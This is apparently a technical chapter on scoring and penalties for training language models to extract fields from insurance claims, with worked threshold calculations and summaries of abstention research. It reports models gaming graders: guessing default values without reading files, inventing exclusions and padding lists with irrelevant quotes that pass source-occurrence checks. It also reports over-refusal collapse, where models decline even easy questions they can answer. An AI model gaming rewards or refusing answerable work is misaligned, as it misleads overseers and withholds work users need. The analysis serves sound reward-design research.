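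Minimum lengths for lists have a similar effect. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested eight models on documents that contained none of the requested items. The models listed at least one item in 35% of outputs when the schema had no minimum, and in 82% when the software enforced a minimum of one. Allowing "N/A" reduced the 82% figure to 30%. It helped less when the schema required three or five items and the document had fewer. In those cases, the share of outputs that listed more items than the document contained fell from 90% to 51%.

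### Separate entries for absent and unsure

The insurer can avoid these ambiguities by adding a status field next to the clause. In this example, a record without an explicit status is invalid.

| Situation | Status | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| The coverage letter applies clause 14 | cited | clause 14 |
| The letter cites no exclusion | absent | null |
| The file has no coverage letter | no letter | null |
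| The letter says clause 14 may apply | possible | clause 14 |
| The model cannot tell what the letter says | unsure | null |

Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between "absent" and "no letter" for checkboxes. An unmarked box is false if its page is in the file, and null if the page is missing. For some scanned forms, they accept either value for a blank box. This is fairer to systems given an ambiguous form, but on the insurer's injury field it would merge "no injury" with "not stated in the claim".

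An extraction model can mark a finding "possible" because the document hedges, or "unsure" because the model can't tell what the document says. *ChestPheNoT* labels each finding present, absent or uncertain, using software that classifies what the report says about it. "Uncertain" there means that the report hedges, so a model can be confident that it is the right answer. A schema with only one "uncertain" option would mix hedged letters with pages the model couldn't read.

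The reference record never contains the status "unsure", because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the model can read. Under exact matching, "unsure" therefore always scores 0, while a blind guess of "absent" is still right on most claims. The new status makes refusals visible, but training won't reward the model for using it until the grader awards points for "unsure".

### Quoted passages as evidence

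The insurer can also require a passage copied from the file as evidence for each clause. Simple code can catch invented quotes by checking whether the text occurs in the document, but a real quote may still not support the answer. Barali and Paudel asked a model to extract at least three requests from an email that contained only one, and it filled the list with another sentence and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". Across their tests in which the schema showed a minimum but did not enforce it, 47% of the surplus entries passed a check that the text occurred in the source.

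*ChestPheNoT* measures whether a passage occurs in the report and whether it supports the finding. More than 99% of the system's final passages occur in the report, partly because it discards most passages it cannot find there. A stricter F1 score also requires the right status and a passage that a language model judges relevant. On 200 reports from another institution, this score was 82.6% for present findings, 41.6% for absent ones and 18.2% for uncertain ones. The training reward did not include the quality of the evidence.

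Language models used as judges can be unreliable about evidence too. Vosoughi and colleagues asked their checkers to quote the relevant checklist entry or reply "not listed". When the entry was missing, the training checker correctly replied "not listed" in 78% of cases. MedGemma never did, and in 42% of cases it quoted the sentence it was supposed to be checking.

Finding the exact source is also harder than extracting the value. The best system in Zhang and colleagues' tests had an F1 of 95.6% for values, 84.9% when it also had to identify the right page, and 46.4% when it had to mark the exact location. They give credit for a location only if the value is correct, and an insurer should do the same with quotes. Giving separate points for any passage in the file would reward copying an arbitrary sentence.

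An absent value usually has no passage to quote. Zhang and colleagues don't require a location for a null, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but in training this would make entering "absent" even easier than entering a clause. The insurer could ask for the paragraph of the coverage letter that states the decision, whether or not it cites an exclusion. A model would then have to find the letter before entering "absent", although it could still copy the paragraph without checking it for a clause.

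## Setting the price of wrong values and blanks

To make "unsure" worth using, the insurer has to score it above a wrong value and below a correct one. The sizes of the two gaps determine how likely a value must be to be correct before entering it scores better on average than "unsure".

### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct value earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and "unsure" earns 0. If the model's best value has a probability p of being right, entering it earns an average of p − λ(1 − p). This is more than 0 when

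p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, 90% for 9 and 95% for 19. "Absent" counts as a value here because it is a statement about the document and can be wrong.

If "unsure" earns a credit c instead of 0, the threshold becomes

p > (c + λ) / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong value and a credit of 0.5 for a blank give the same 75% confidence threshold as a penalty of 3 with no credit for blanks. The credit has to stay below 1, the score for a correct value, or entering a value is never worthwhile.

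The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls λ/(1 + λ) Chow's threshold, after Chow's 1970 paper on when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of risking an error.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used the same reasoning to explain why language models make things up. They proved that when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining. They proposed stating a threshold t in each question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes, much as some exam instructions state that wrong answers lose marks. Their examples list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of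 0.75, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would lower the threshold to about 0.67.

In their follow-up article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and decline when its two answers were inconsistent. This lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. Someone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have rejected the one that made far fewer mistakes. The experiment tested answers from memory, not extraction, but the same arithmetic applies to any grader that gives no credit for "unsure".

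### A penalty without an "unsure" option

Suppose the insurer deducts 3 points for a wrong clause but leaves "unsure" out of the schema. A value that is correct with probability p then scores 4p − 3 points on average. This rises with p, so the most probable value is still the best entry, and a model that hasn't read the file should still enter "absent".

In general, the penalty turns a field's score into

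(1 + λ) × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − λ

The final −λ is the same for every sample, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's average. The factor of 1 + λ remains, so the penalty has the same effect as multiplying the field's weight by that factor. With a penalty of 3 on the clause and none elsewhere, the clause accounts for four sevenths of the total weight. On the leaking-pipe claim, the four samples score 1, 0, 0 and −0.25. Before any division by the standard deviation, their advantages are +0.81, −0.19, −0.19 and −0.44, the same as if the clause had four times its normal weight and no penalty. If every field has the same penalty, the relative weights don't change.

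This equivalence holds only if every wrong value in the field carries the same penalty. If a wrong "absent" is penalized by 5 and a wrong clause isn't penalized, blindly guessing "absent" scores −0.8 on average and blindly guessing "clause 14" scores 0.015. Without an "unsure" option, the model would score higher by inventing exclusions than by guessing "absent".

### Fields where guessing still pays

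When a model can answer "unsure", blindly guessing the default value scores worse on average than "unsure" if the penalty for a wrong value exceeds q/(1 − q), where q is the base rate of the default value.

| Field | Default and base rate | Penalty above which "unsure" beats a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| currency | USD, 90% | 9 |
| injury_reported | no, 95% | 19 |
| incident_date | none worth guessing | close to 0 |
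| exclusion_clause | absent, 70% | 2.33 |

A penalty of 3 therefore removes the advantage of blind guessing on the exclusion clause but not on injuries, where a model that enters "no" on every claim still averages 0.80, compared with 0 for "unsure". Penalties work well on fields where no value is much more common than the others, but blind guessing scored lowest on those fields even without a penalty.

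The penalty does affect a skewed field on claims where the model has found some reason for doubt. If a claim mentions a hospital visit and the model puts the chance of an injury at 30%, "no" is only 70% likely to be right, and a penalty of 3 makes "unsure" the better entry. This requires the model to read the file, since otherwise it won't find the hospital visit.

Guessing is harder to deter in a model that reads only the first page than in a blind one, because the first-page model can be more confident. The model described earlier is right 60% of the time when it guesses a clause from the cause of the damage and 90% of the time when it enters "absent". With a penalty of 3, it should switch to "unsure" wherever it now guesses a clause and keep entering "absent" elsewhere. In 1,000 claims, this eliminates all 160 of its invented exclusions, but it still misses 60 clauses. The penalty would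 have to be above 9 for "unsure" to score better than "absent" on average.

Raising the penalty on the injury field above 19 would make a blind "no" score worse on average than "unsure", but it would also require 95% confidence for a "yes". A model that is 90% sure of an injury, based on good evidence, would then score better by entering "unsure". The insurer can avoid this by setting a high penalty for a wrong "no" and a lower one for a wrong "yes".

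### Fitting the scores between 0 and 1

OpenAI's graders return a grade between 0 and 1, so they can't give a wrong value −3. The insurer can add λ to every score and divide by 1 + λ, which changes no decision:

| | Correct | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Same rule from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

On the second scale, the credit for "unsure" equals the probability of being right above which a model should answer. If "unsure" earns 75% credit, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues use this scale in their 2026 experiments because they find its incentives easier to understand.

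Not every service has this limit. Reward functions for Amazon's Nova models typically return scores from −1 to 1, according to HKU SPACE's *How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda*, a repost of an AWS article. On Nova, the insurer could divide the original scores by 3, so that a correct value earns 0.33, "unsure" earns 0 and a wrong value earns −1.

In OpenAI's formula language, the exclusion field's score could be

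exclusion + 0.75 * unsure

Here `exclusion` is 1 if both the status and the clause match the reference record, and `unsure` is 1 if the model chose that status. They can't both be 1, because the reference record never contains "unsure". The worked example in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide has a similar-looking value, "needs review", in its `compliant` field. But the reference answers use that value when the security policy doesn't settle the question, so the grader marks it right or wrong like any other answer, and a model gets no credit for choosing it just because it has trouble reading the policy.

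The 0-to-1 scale also avoids two problems with negative scores. With a penalty of 3 on all four fields, a valid record with two correct values and two wrong ones scores −1, while a gate gives 0 to output that doesn't parse, so the model would score higher by writing broken JSON. On the 0-to-1 scale, the valid record scores 0.5 and the gate's 0 is the lowest possible score. Multiplying field scores is also safe on this scale, whereas two scores of −3 would multiply to +9.

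### The points for every case

The table applies a penalty of 3 to the exclusion field, with a separate status for "unsure".

| Reference record | Model's entry | Exact match | With penalty | From 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clause 14 | clause 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| clause 14 | clause 9 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| clause 14 | absent | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| clause 14 | unsure | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| absent | absent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
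| absent | clause 14 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| absent | unsure | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

"Unsure" scores the same whether or not the claim cites a clause, so the model can't gain by guessing which kind of claim it has. This is no longer true if the schema uses a single null for both "unsure" and "no clause". If null scored 1 on claims without a clause and 0.75 on the rest, always entering null would average 0.925, giving the model even more incentive to leave the field empty than under exact matching.

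When the insurer converts each field to the 0-to-1 scale separately, the credit for "unsure" sets the field's threshold and the weight sets its importance. On the original scale, the penalty changes both. To preserve the original balance between fields with different penalties, the insurer has to multiply each converted score by its field's 1 + λ before averaging.

The insurer also has to recalculate the blind-guess score. With a penalty of 3 on every field, the best blind record enters "USD" and "no" and marks the other two fields "unsure". On the 0-to-1 scale it scores (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.84, compared with 0.64 under exact matching. The score is higher because a record marked "unsure" in every field gets 0.75, not because guessing has become more attractive. The useful part of the scale is therefore much narrower, and a score of 0.85, which once looked respectable, is now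 barely above what a model can get without reading the document.

### Deriving the penalty from costs

The insurer can calculate the penalty from what mistakes cost. Let E be the cost of an error that nobody detects and R the cost of having a person check the field. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, entering a value costs (1 − p) × E on average and "unsure" costs R. Entering the value is cheaper when p exceeds 1 − R/E, and the penalty that produces this threshold is

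λ = E/R − 1

The costs in this table are fictitious.

| Field | Undetected error | Review | Penalty | Threshold | Does a blind guess still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| currency | $8 | $2 | 3 | 75% | yes |
| injury_reported | $300 | $3 | 99 | 99% | no |
| incident_date | $8 | $2 | 3 | 75% | no |
| exclusion_clause | $240 | $20 | 11 | 92% | no |

Kalai and colleagues considered penalties based on real harm impractical for public benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and the users. An insurer grading a model on its own claims can set such penalties more easily, because it has one application and can estimate the costs of wrong values and blanks from its records.

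Costs can justify a penalty large enough to deter guessing even on a very skewed field, but they can also show that declining isn't worth it. A blind "USD" costs the insurer an average of $0.80 per claim and a review costs $2, so the insurer would rather have the guess. A model that reads the currency correctly on 99% of claims would be better still, reducing the average cost to $0.08, but the answering threshold gives the model no incentive to read because it compares guessing only with declining.

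The insurer can also use these error costs to weight each field's 0-to-1 score. A record's score then equals 1 minus its total cost divided by $556, the sum of the four error costs. The injury and exclusion fields carry 97% of the weight. This is a fair way to measure the finished model, but the date and currency fields would have little influence in training.

Reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the value of "unsure". If a reviewer misses or misidentifies the clause on 5% of claims, each review costs $20 plus an expected $12 in errors. The penalty then falls from 11 to 6.5 and the threshold from 92% to 87%. A shortage of reviewers has a similar effect, since each additional claim in the queue delays the others.

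A single error cost per field is also a simplification. Suppose that a missed injury costs $600, a false one costs $15 because a phone call to the customer corrects it, and a review still costs $3. "No" is then the cheapest entry if the chance of an injury is below 0.5%, "yes" is cheapest if it is above 80%, and anything in between should go to a reviewer. Dividing each cost by $600 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 1 for a correct value, 0.995 for "unsure", 0.975 for a false injury and 0 for a missed one. At a 5% injury rate, a blind "no" costs $30 on average, ten times as much as a review. A model that puts the chance of an injury at 90% can report it without a review.

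*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also recommends a separate threshold for each class, but for a different reason. It shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. For example, a model that is overconfident about "absent" but not about the clauses may need a higher threshold for "absent" even if both kinds of error carry the same penalty.

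Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that scores of +1, −1 and 0 fix the threshold at 50% however hard the question is. The cost calculation suggests that a fixed threshold is right when errors and reviews cost the same on easy and hard documents. A hard document already makes "unsure" more attractive by lowering p, the model's chance of being right. Pan, Zhao and colleagues' alternative credit for declining, 1 − 2p, also leaves the threshold at 50%, because it exceeds the expected score for answering, 2p − 1, only when p is below one half. It does change how strongly the reward favours the better option.

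### Scoring at several thresholds

An insurer that is unsure of its costs can compare models at several penalties. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) proposes doing this on public benchmarks and letting models decline as a separate action. Any scoring rule that ranks a correct answer above declining, and declining no lower than a wrong answer, is equivalent to some threshold, so comparing models across all thresholds covers every such rule.

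The table does this for the exclusion field. It adds a hypothetical cautious model that is right on 70% of claims, wrong on 5% and unsure on 25%.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| Reading model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Cautious model | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Always "unsure" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

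Without a penalty for wrong values, the cautious model scores no better than one that always enters "absent". A penalty of 1 is enough to rank the cautious model first. The reading model is right on 80% of claims and never declines, so it is better than no model only if the penalty is below 4.

Ravikumar rescored published results from 2024 on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. GPT-4o ranked second of eight models on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, below Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. With a penalty of 2, the most accurate model, o1-preview, fell to fifth. A model that declined every question would have outscored all eight at both penalties.

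A ranking that a system can win by never answering is a problem, since such a system is useless. Ravikumar answers that a sweep shows the penalty at which each model stops being worth consulting, and recommends reporting how often each model declines. The sweep is also limited because it rescores answers the models gave without knowing the penalty. Kalai and colleagues instead stated the rule in the prompt, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. All four models they tested, among the strongest in late 2025, declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough, and each scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9.

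Ravikumar also considers the objection that developers have already taught models to decline to answer more often without any change to benchmarks. That objection weakens the case for reforming public leaderboards, but it doesn't help an insurer whose own grader rewards guessing during training. The proposal covers only answers that are clearly right or wrong, so it suits dates and clause numbers better than free-text descriptions.

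A model may also decline more often for some groups than for others. If it enters "unsure" more often on claims in Spanish, the customers who file them wait longer for a decision. Ravikumar recommends comparing how often the model declines and how accurate its attempted answers are across groups, on items of similar difficulty, to tell whether it is less capable on some groups' documents or just declines more often on them.

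Errors in the reference records limit how high the penalty can go. If a share ε of the reference values is wrong in ways the model can't predict, even a perfect reader matches the reference only 1 − ε of the time. Entering a value then has a higher expected score than "unsure" only if the penalty is below (1 − ε)/ε. With 2% of references wrong, any penalty above 49 makes "unsure" the best entry on every claim, even those the model has read correctly. The penalty of 99 on the injury field would therefore require reference records that are more than 99% accurate. Ravikumar cites an average error rate of 6.49% for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, which would put the limit at about 14.

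These thresholds describe the best policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chances of being right. Training may not produce that policy. Che and colleagues show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can shift the threshold to 50%, whatever penalty the designer chose.

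## Training a model to leave fields blank or state its confidence

A model that maximised its expected score would decline whenever its chance of being right fell below the answering threshold. But training only moves a model towards the best-scoring records among those it samples. Several research groups have trained language models with a reward for declining, with results ranging from half as many errors to a model that declines everything. Nearly all of these experiments use question answering, where "I don't know" replaces "unsure", so applying their results to extraction is an inference.

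### How ordinary training removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. They then gave the models questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a necessary number removed. The three larger models declined to answer at most 9% of these questions on each of three tests, and usually 1% or less.

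Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, where "I don't know" earned the point, raised the larger models' refusal rates to 70–99%. The smallest model still declined no more than 4% of the unanswerable mathematics questions. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 5 points on four of the five tests and by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, which has only 40 problems.

Here, "I don't know" was the correct answer only when a question was missing information, and a model that gave it because it was stuck on an answerable problem earned nothing. In extraction terms, the answer was closer to "absent" than to "unsure". An insurer could copy the method by removing the coverage letter from some files and changing the reference value to "no letter". The insurer would know which page it had removed. Shi and colleagues instead had a language model alter the problems, and found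 that about 13% of the ones they checked were not valid unanswerable questions.

Adding unanswerable questions to training doesn't always make a model much more likely to abstain. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When they first gave it supervised training on 5,000 worked searches, making 30% of the reinforcement learning questions unanswerable raised its refusal rate on the test questions only from 0.2% to 1.8%. This was probably because the supervised model almost never sampled a refusal, so the grader had almost none to reward. Without the supervised stage, the same mixture produced 52% refusals and cut accuracy from 47% to 31%.

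### Rewarding "I don't know" directly

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the answering threshold at 50%. For comparison, the researchers also trained with a right-or-wrong reward that gives −1 for both declining and answering wrongly. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

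| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-level reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Much of the difference comes from groups of samples that contain only wrong answers and refusals. Under the right-or-wrong reward, every sample in such a group scores −1, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Under the three-level reward, the refusals score above the group's average and become more likely.

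Some CRAG questions name the possible answers, as in "Which is larger, A or B?", so they resemble an extraction field with a short list of values. The three-level reward cut the error rate on these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%, while supervised training on correct answers raised it to 48.5%. A field like the insurer's injury field is harder, because a guess is right 95% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for declining, which set the answering threshold at 25% and 75%. The model declined 15.4% of questions at the lower threshold and 33.7% at the higher one. They conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they score models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also counts declining as 0. If declining is worth 0.5 to the user, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. If it is worth −0.5, the model trained with 0 scores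 25.2 and the one trained with −0.5 scores 23.1. The best training reward therefore depends partly on what declining is worth to the user, as the cost calculation for the insurer suggested.

Small changes in this reward can have large effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

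| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: declined | Qwen 4B: correct | Qwen 4B: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

The untrained models were right 46.8% and 67.5% of the time when they had to choose one of the four answers. The Granite model stopped answering most questions once the threshold rose above its average accuracy. The Qwen model kept answering, and its accuracy stayed above every threshold tested. A model that could distinguish the questions it would get right from the rest would have kept answering them at any threshold. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

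The Granite model declined 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before training and none after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues then gave the model supervised training with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, it declined 39% of the problems. Compared with the untrained model, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and correct answers from 46% to 35%. An insurer that adds an "unsure" status may similarly need to show the model some examples of it before the grader can have any effect.

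### Why declining can take over early

At the start of training, a model's attempts at hard questions are mostly wrong, so declining looks better than it will later. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, among groups sampled early in training that mixed refusals with other outcomes, most had only refusals and wrong answers. In such a group, rewarding refusals even slightly more than wrong answers makes refusals more likely. With the three-level reward and 64 questions per batch, the paper's Llama model soon declined every question. All samples then scored the same, so learning stopped.

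Zhang, Fan and colleagues found a more extreme case with their search model. They gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. Without the supervised stage, the model declined 99.9% of questions and got none right, for an average score of about 0.05. The same model reached 49% accuracy when declining scored 0, so declining earned it about a tenth of the score it could have reached. After the supervised stage, even a reward of 0.8 for declining led to only 44% refusals. A model that already searches competently has correct answers among its samples, and these score higher than refusals.

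KARL's remedy has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, under which groups containing only refusals and wrong answers have no effect on training. For the other half, declining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any sample in the group is right, and +1 if none is. The second stage applies this group-based rule to every question. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, with a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

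| Training | Llama 8B: correct | Llama 8B: wrong | Score | Qwen 7B: correct | Qwen 7B: wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 12.6 | 37.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Three-level | 34.9% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.0 | 26.3% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Gao and colleagues report that KARL scores best on both models under a reliability measure that penalises very frequent refusals. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, KARL is slightly ahead on Llama and behind the three-level reward on Qwen, though it keeps more correct answers on both. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped declining to answer and did not start again in the second stage, because no sample contained a refusal. A model can get stuck on a default value in the same way.

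KARL's rule would work poorly on the insurer's exclusion field. It treats a question as within the model's ability if any sample is right. Guessing "absent" without reading the file is right on 70% of claims, so the rule would count lucky guesses as knowledge. If a model can't read the file and samples only "absent" and "unsure", "absent" would earn an average of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and "unsure" would earn an average of −0.40.

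Pan and colleagues also use the group to set the reward for declining, at 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers that are right. They found that changing the reward itself can also lower the advantage of right answers. Suppose that one of eight samples is right, five are wrong and two decline. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the right answer's advantage is 2.12 and each declining sample's is 0.71. Here p is 1/6, so the formula raises the reward for declining to 0.67. This increases the group's average and standard deviation, and the right answer's advantage falls to 1.54.

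Their method, TIAR, instead computes the advantages with the original rewards and then adds 1 − 2p to those of the refusals. In the example, the right answer keeps its advantage of 2.12 and each refusal gets 1.37. The measured gains are small. TIAR had the best or joint-best F1 for declining on two of six representative datasets with a Llama model and on three of the six with a Qwen model. Each result comes from a single training run.

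Zhang, Fan and colleagues set a separate reward for each question, based on how often the model answered it correctly before this training, and lower it when the model declines too often. This prevented the collapse in the model without supervised training, which reached 46% accuracy with 25% refusals. In the model with supervised training, the benefit over a fixed reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1, the best fixed setting scores 0.297 and the best adaptive one 0.299.

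When a schema has no "unsure" option, a model can similarly retreat to whichever value seems safest. In *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to score artificial résumés and mark each candidate as selected or rejected. In early experiments, harsh penalties made the model excessively negative. The paper includes no figures for this and doesn't list the penalties, so it is unclear whether rejecting too many candidates was the best response to the reward or a failure of training.

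Their final reward gives 2 points for a correct selection, 0 for a correct rejection, −1 for a wrong selection and −2 for a wrong rejection. On these points alone, selecting a candidate has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that the candidate is qualified exceeds 20%. They also used a low learning rate and one pass through the data. Accuracy on 104 test résumés rose from 89.4% to 91.4%, a difference of two candidates whom the earlier model had wrongly selected. The insurer could see the same effect if it penalised invented exclusions heavily and missed ones lightly, because "absent" would then be both the most common value and the safest.

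### Declining questions the model can answer

A model can also stop answering questions that it gets right almost every time. Che and colleagues explain how this happens with a simplified model that first decides whether to answer. Let v be the log-odds of answering, σ the corresponding probability, and m the average score for answering, p − λ(1 − p). Declining scores 0, so the expected score is σ × m, and the reward pushes v with a force of

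σ(1 − σ) × m

If training also penalises drift from the original model with strength β, and the original log-odds were v₀, the penalty pulls v back with a force of

σ(1 − σ) × β(v − v₀)

The push towards better behaviour and the pull towards the original model both contain the factor σ(1 − σ), where σ is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Both forces therefore nearly vanish once answers are rare. Few samples then show whether answering would earn more reward, and the drift penalty barely changes because making a rare answer even rarer hardly alters the overall distribution of outputs.

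The drift penalty does little to discourage total refusal either. If the original model answers 88% of questions, declining all of them adds ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, to the measure of drift. With a typical β of 0.01, this lowers the score by 0.02 points per question. A model that loses more than that by answering everything would score better by declining everything.

Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate v for every question would learn to decline only the ones it should. Real models share parameters across questions, so a loss on hard questions can also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. In their analysis, the collapse requires three conditions:

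- answering every question loses points on average
- all questions share a confidence signal with a limited range
- declining is a separate action that the model can choose

The average reward rises towards 0 during the collapse, because a model that leaves every field blank no longer loses points. A designer who watches only this average would think training was going well.

They tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a penalty of 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%. Four fifths of the training questions were hard ones that the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest were easy ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or declining, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer.

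On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the smaller model's median probability of answering fell in all three runs from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run with the reward signal removed from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. Losses on the hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the gradient of the drift penalty was below 0.0000000002. In the control run, the reward gradient was 108.

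The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed as quickly but later recovered. At first it answered about half of the easy questions when it could decline. By step 10 it had almost stopped answering, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 the median rose to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still declined some questions it should have answered. This was a single run, and a customer would probably have stopped it long before the recovery.

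*TruthRL* and TIAR reduced errors without a runaway collapse. Che and colleagues point out that their training data may not meet the first condition, especially when the model receives retrieved documents. The figures for *TruthRL* support this. With retrieval, the untrained Llama model gave more right answers than wrong ones, so answering already earned a positive average reward at a penalty of 1. The first condition also isn't enough by itself. The search model that received a reward of 0.8 for declining still answered more than half of the questions, although its accuracy of about 53% was far below the 80% threshold.

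Under the first condition, the insurer needs a penalty above 2.33 to deter a model that can't read the field from guessing "absent". But at that penalty, such a model loses points on average if it answers every claim, so it may learn to enter "unsure" everywhere. A model that can read the field still gains from answering at any penalty below 4. The insurer could therefore train the model to read first and then introduce a penalty of about 3. During training, the insurer should track how often the model answers on a set of easy claims, because the average score would not reveal a collapse into always entering "unsure".

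### When every penalty becomes 1

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight samples decline, scoring 0, and one gives an answer. If the answer is right, its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong and the penalty is 3, it scores −3, the group's average is −0.375, the standard deviation is 0.99, and the answer's advantage is −2.65. A penalty of 9 also gives an advantage of −2.65, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty.

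A right answer therefore changes the model as much as a wrong one, whatever penalty the designer set. Training makes the model more likely to answer when it is right more than half the time, so the confidence threshold is 50% and the effective penalty is 1. An insurer that sets a penalty of 3 to require 75% confidence would still train the model to fill in a field when its answer is only 60% likely to be right.

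This happens when answers are much rarer than one per group. When they are more common, the division changes how fast the model learns but not the designed threshold. For a question with a 60% chance of success and a penalty of 3, the model therefore becomes less likely to answer while answers are common and more likely to answer once they are rare. A model that could adjust each question separately would settle at roughly one answer per group, so the group size would determine how often it answers.

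Che and colleagues confirmed the effective penalty of 1 by training only a four-parameter component on top of a frozen model. When the model rarely answered, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same training push. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which the effect sets in by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. The full-model experiments did not divide by the standard deviation, so the division did not cause the collapse in those runs. Nobody has yet measured the effective penalty of 1 in a fully trained language model.

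### One uncertain field among several

In an extraction record, the penalty may keep part of its effect, because variation in the other fields also enters the divisor. The following calculation is an inference, not a published result. It assumes that each of four fields carries a quarter of the weight and that the exclusion field has a penalty of 3. In a group of eight records, seven enter "unsure" in the exclusion field and one enters a value. The record with a value has an average score on the other fields. Some of the remaining seven score one field above average, and an equal number score one field below.

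| Records above or below average on other fields | Advantage if the clause is right | Advantage if it is wrong | Effective penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −2.65 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 | +1.46 | −2.36 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 6 | +0.94 | −1.99 | 2.1 | 68% |

The more the other fields vary between samples, the closer the threshold comes to the intended 75%. This variation shrinks as the model learns to read the date and currency reliably, because the samples then agree on those fields. The penalty on the clause then drifts back towards 1, even though the grader hasn't changed.

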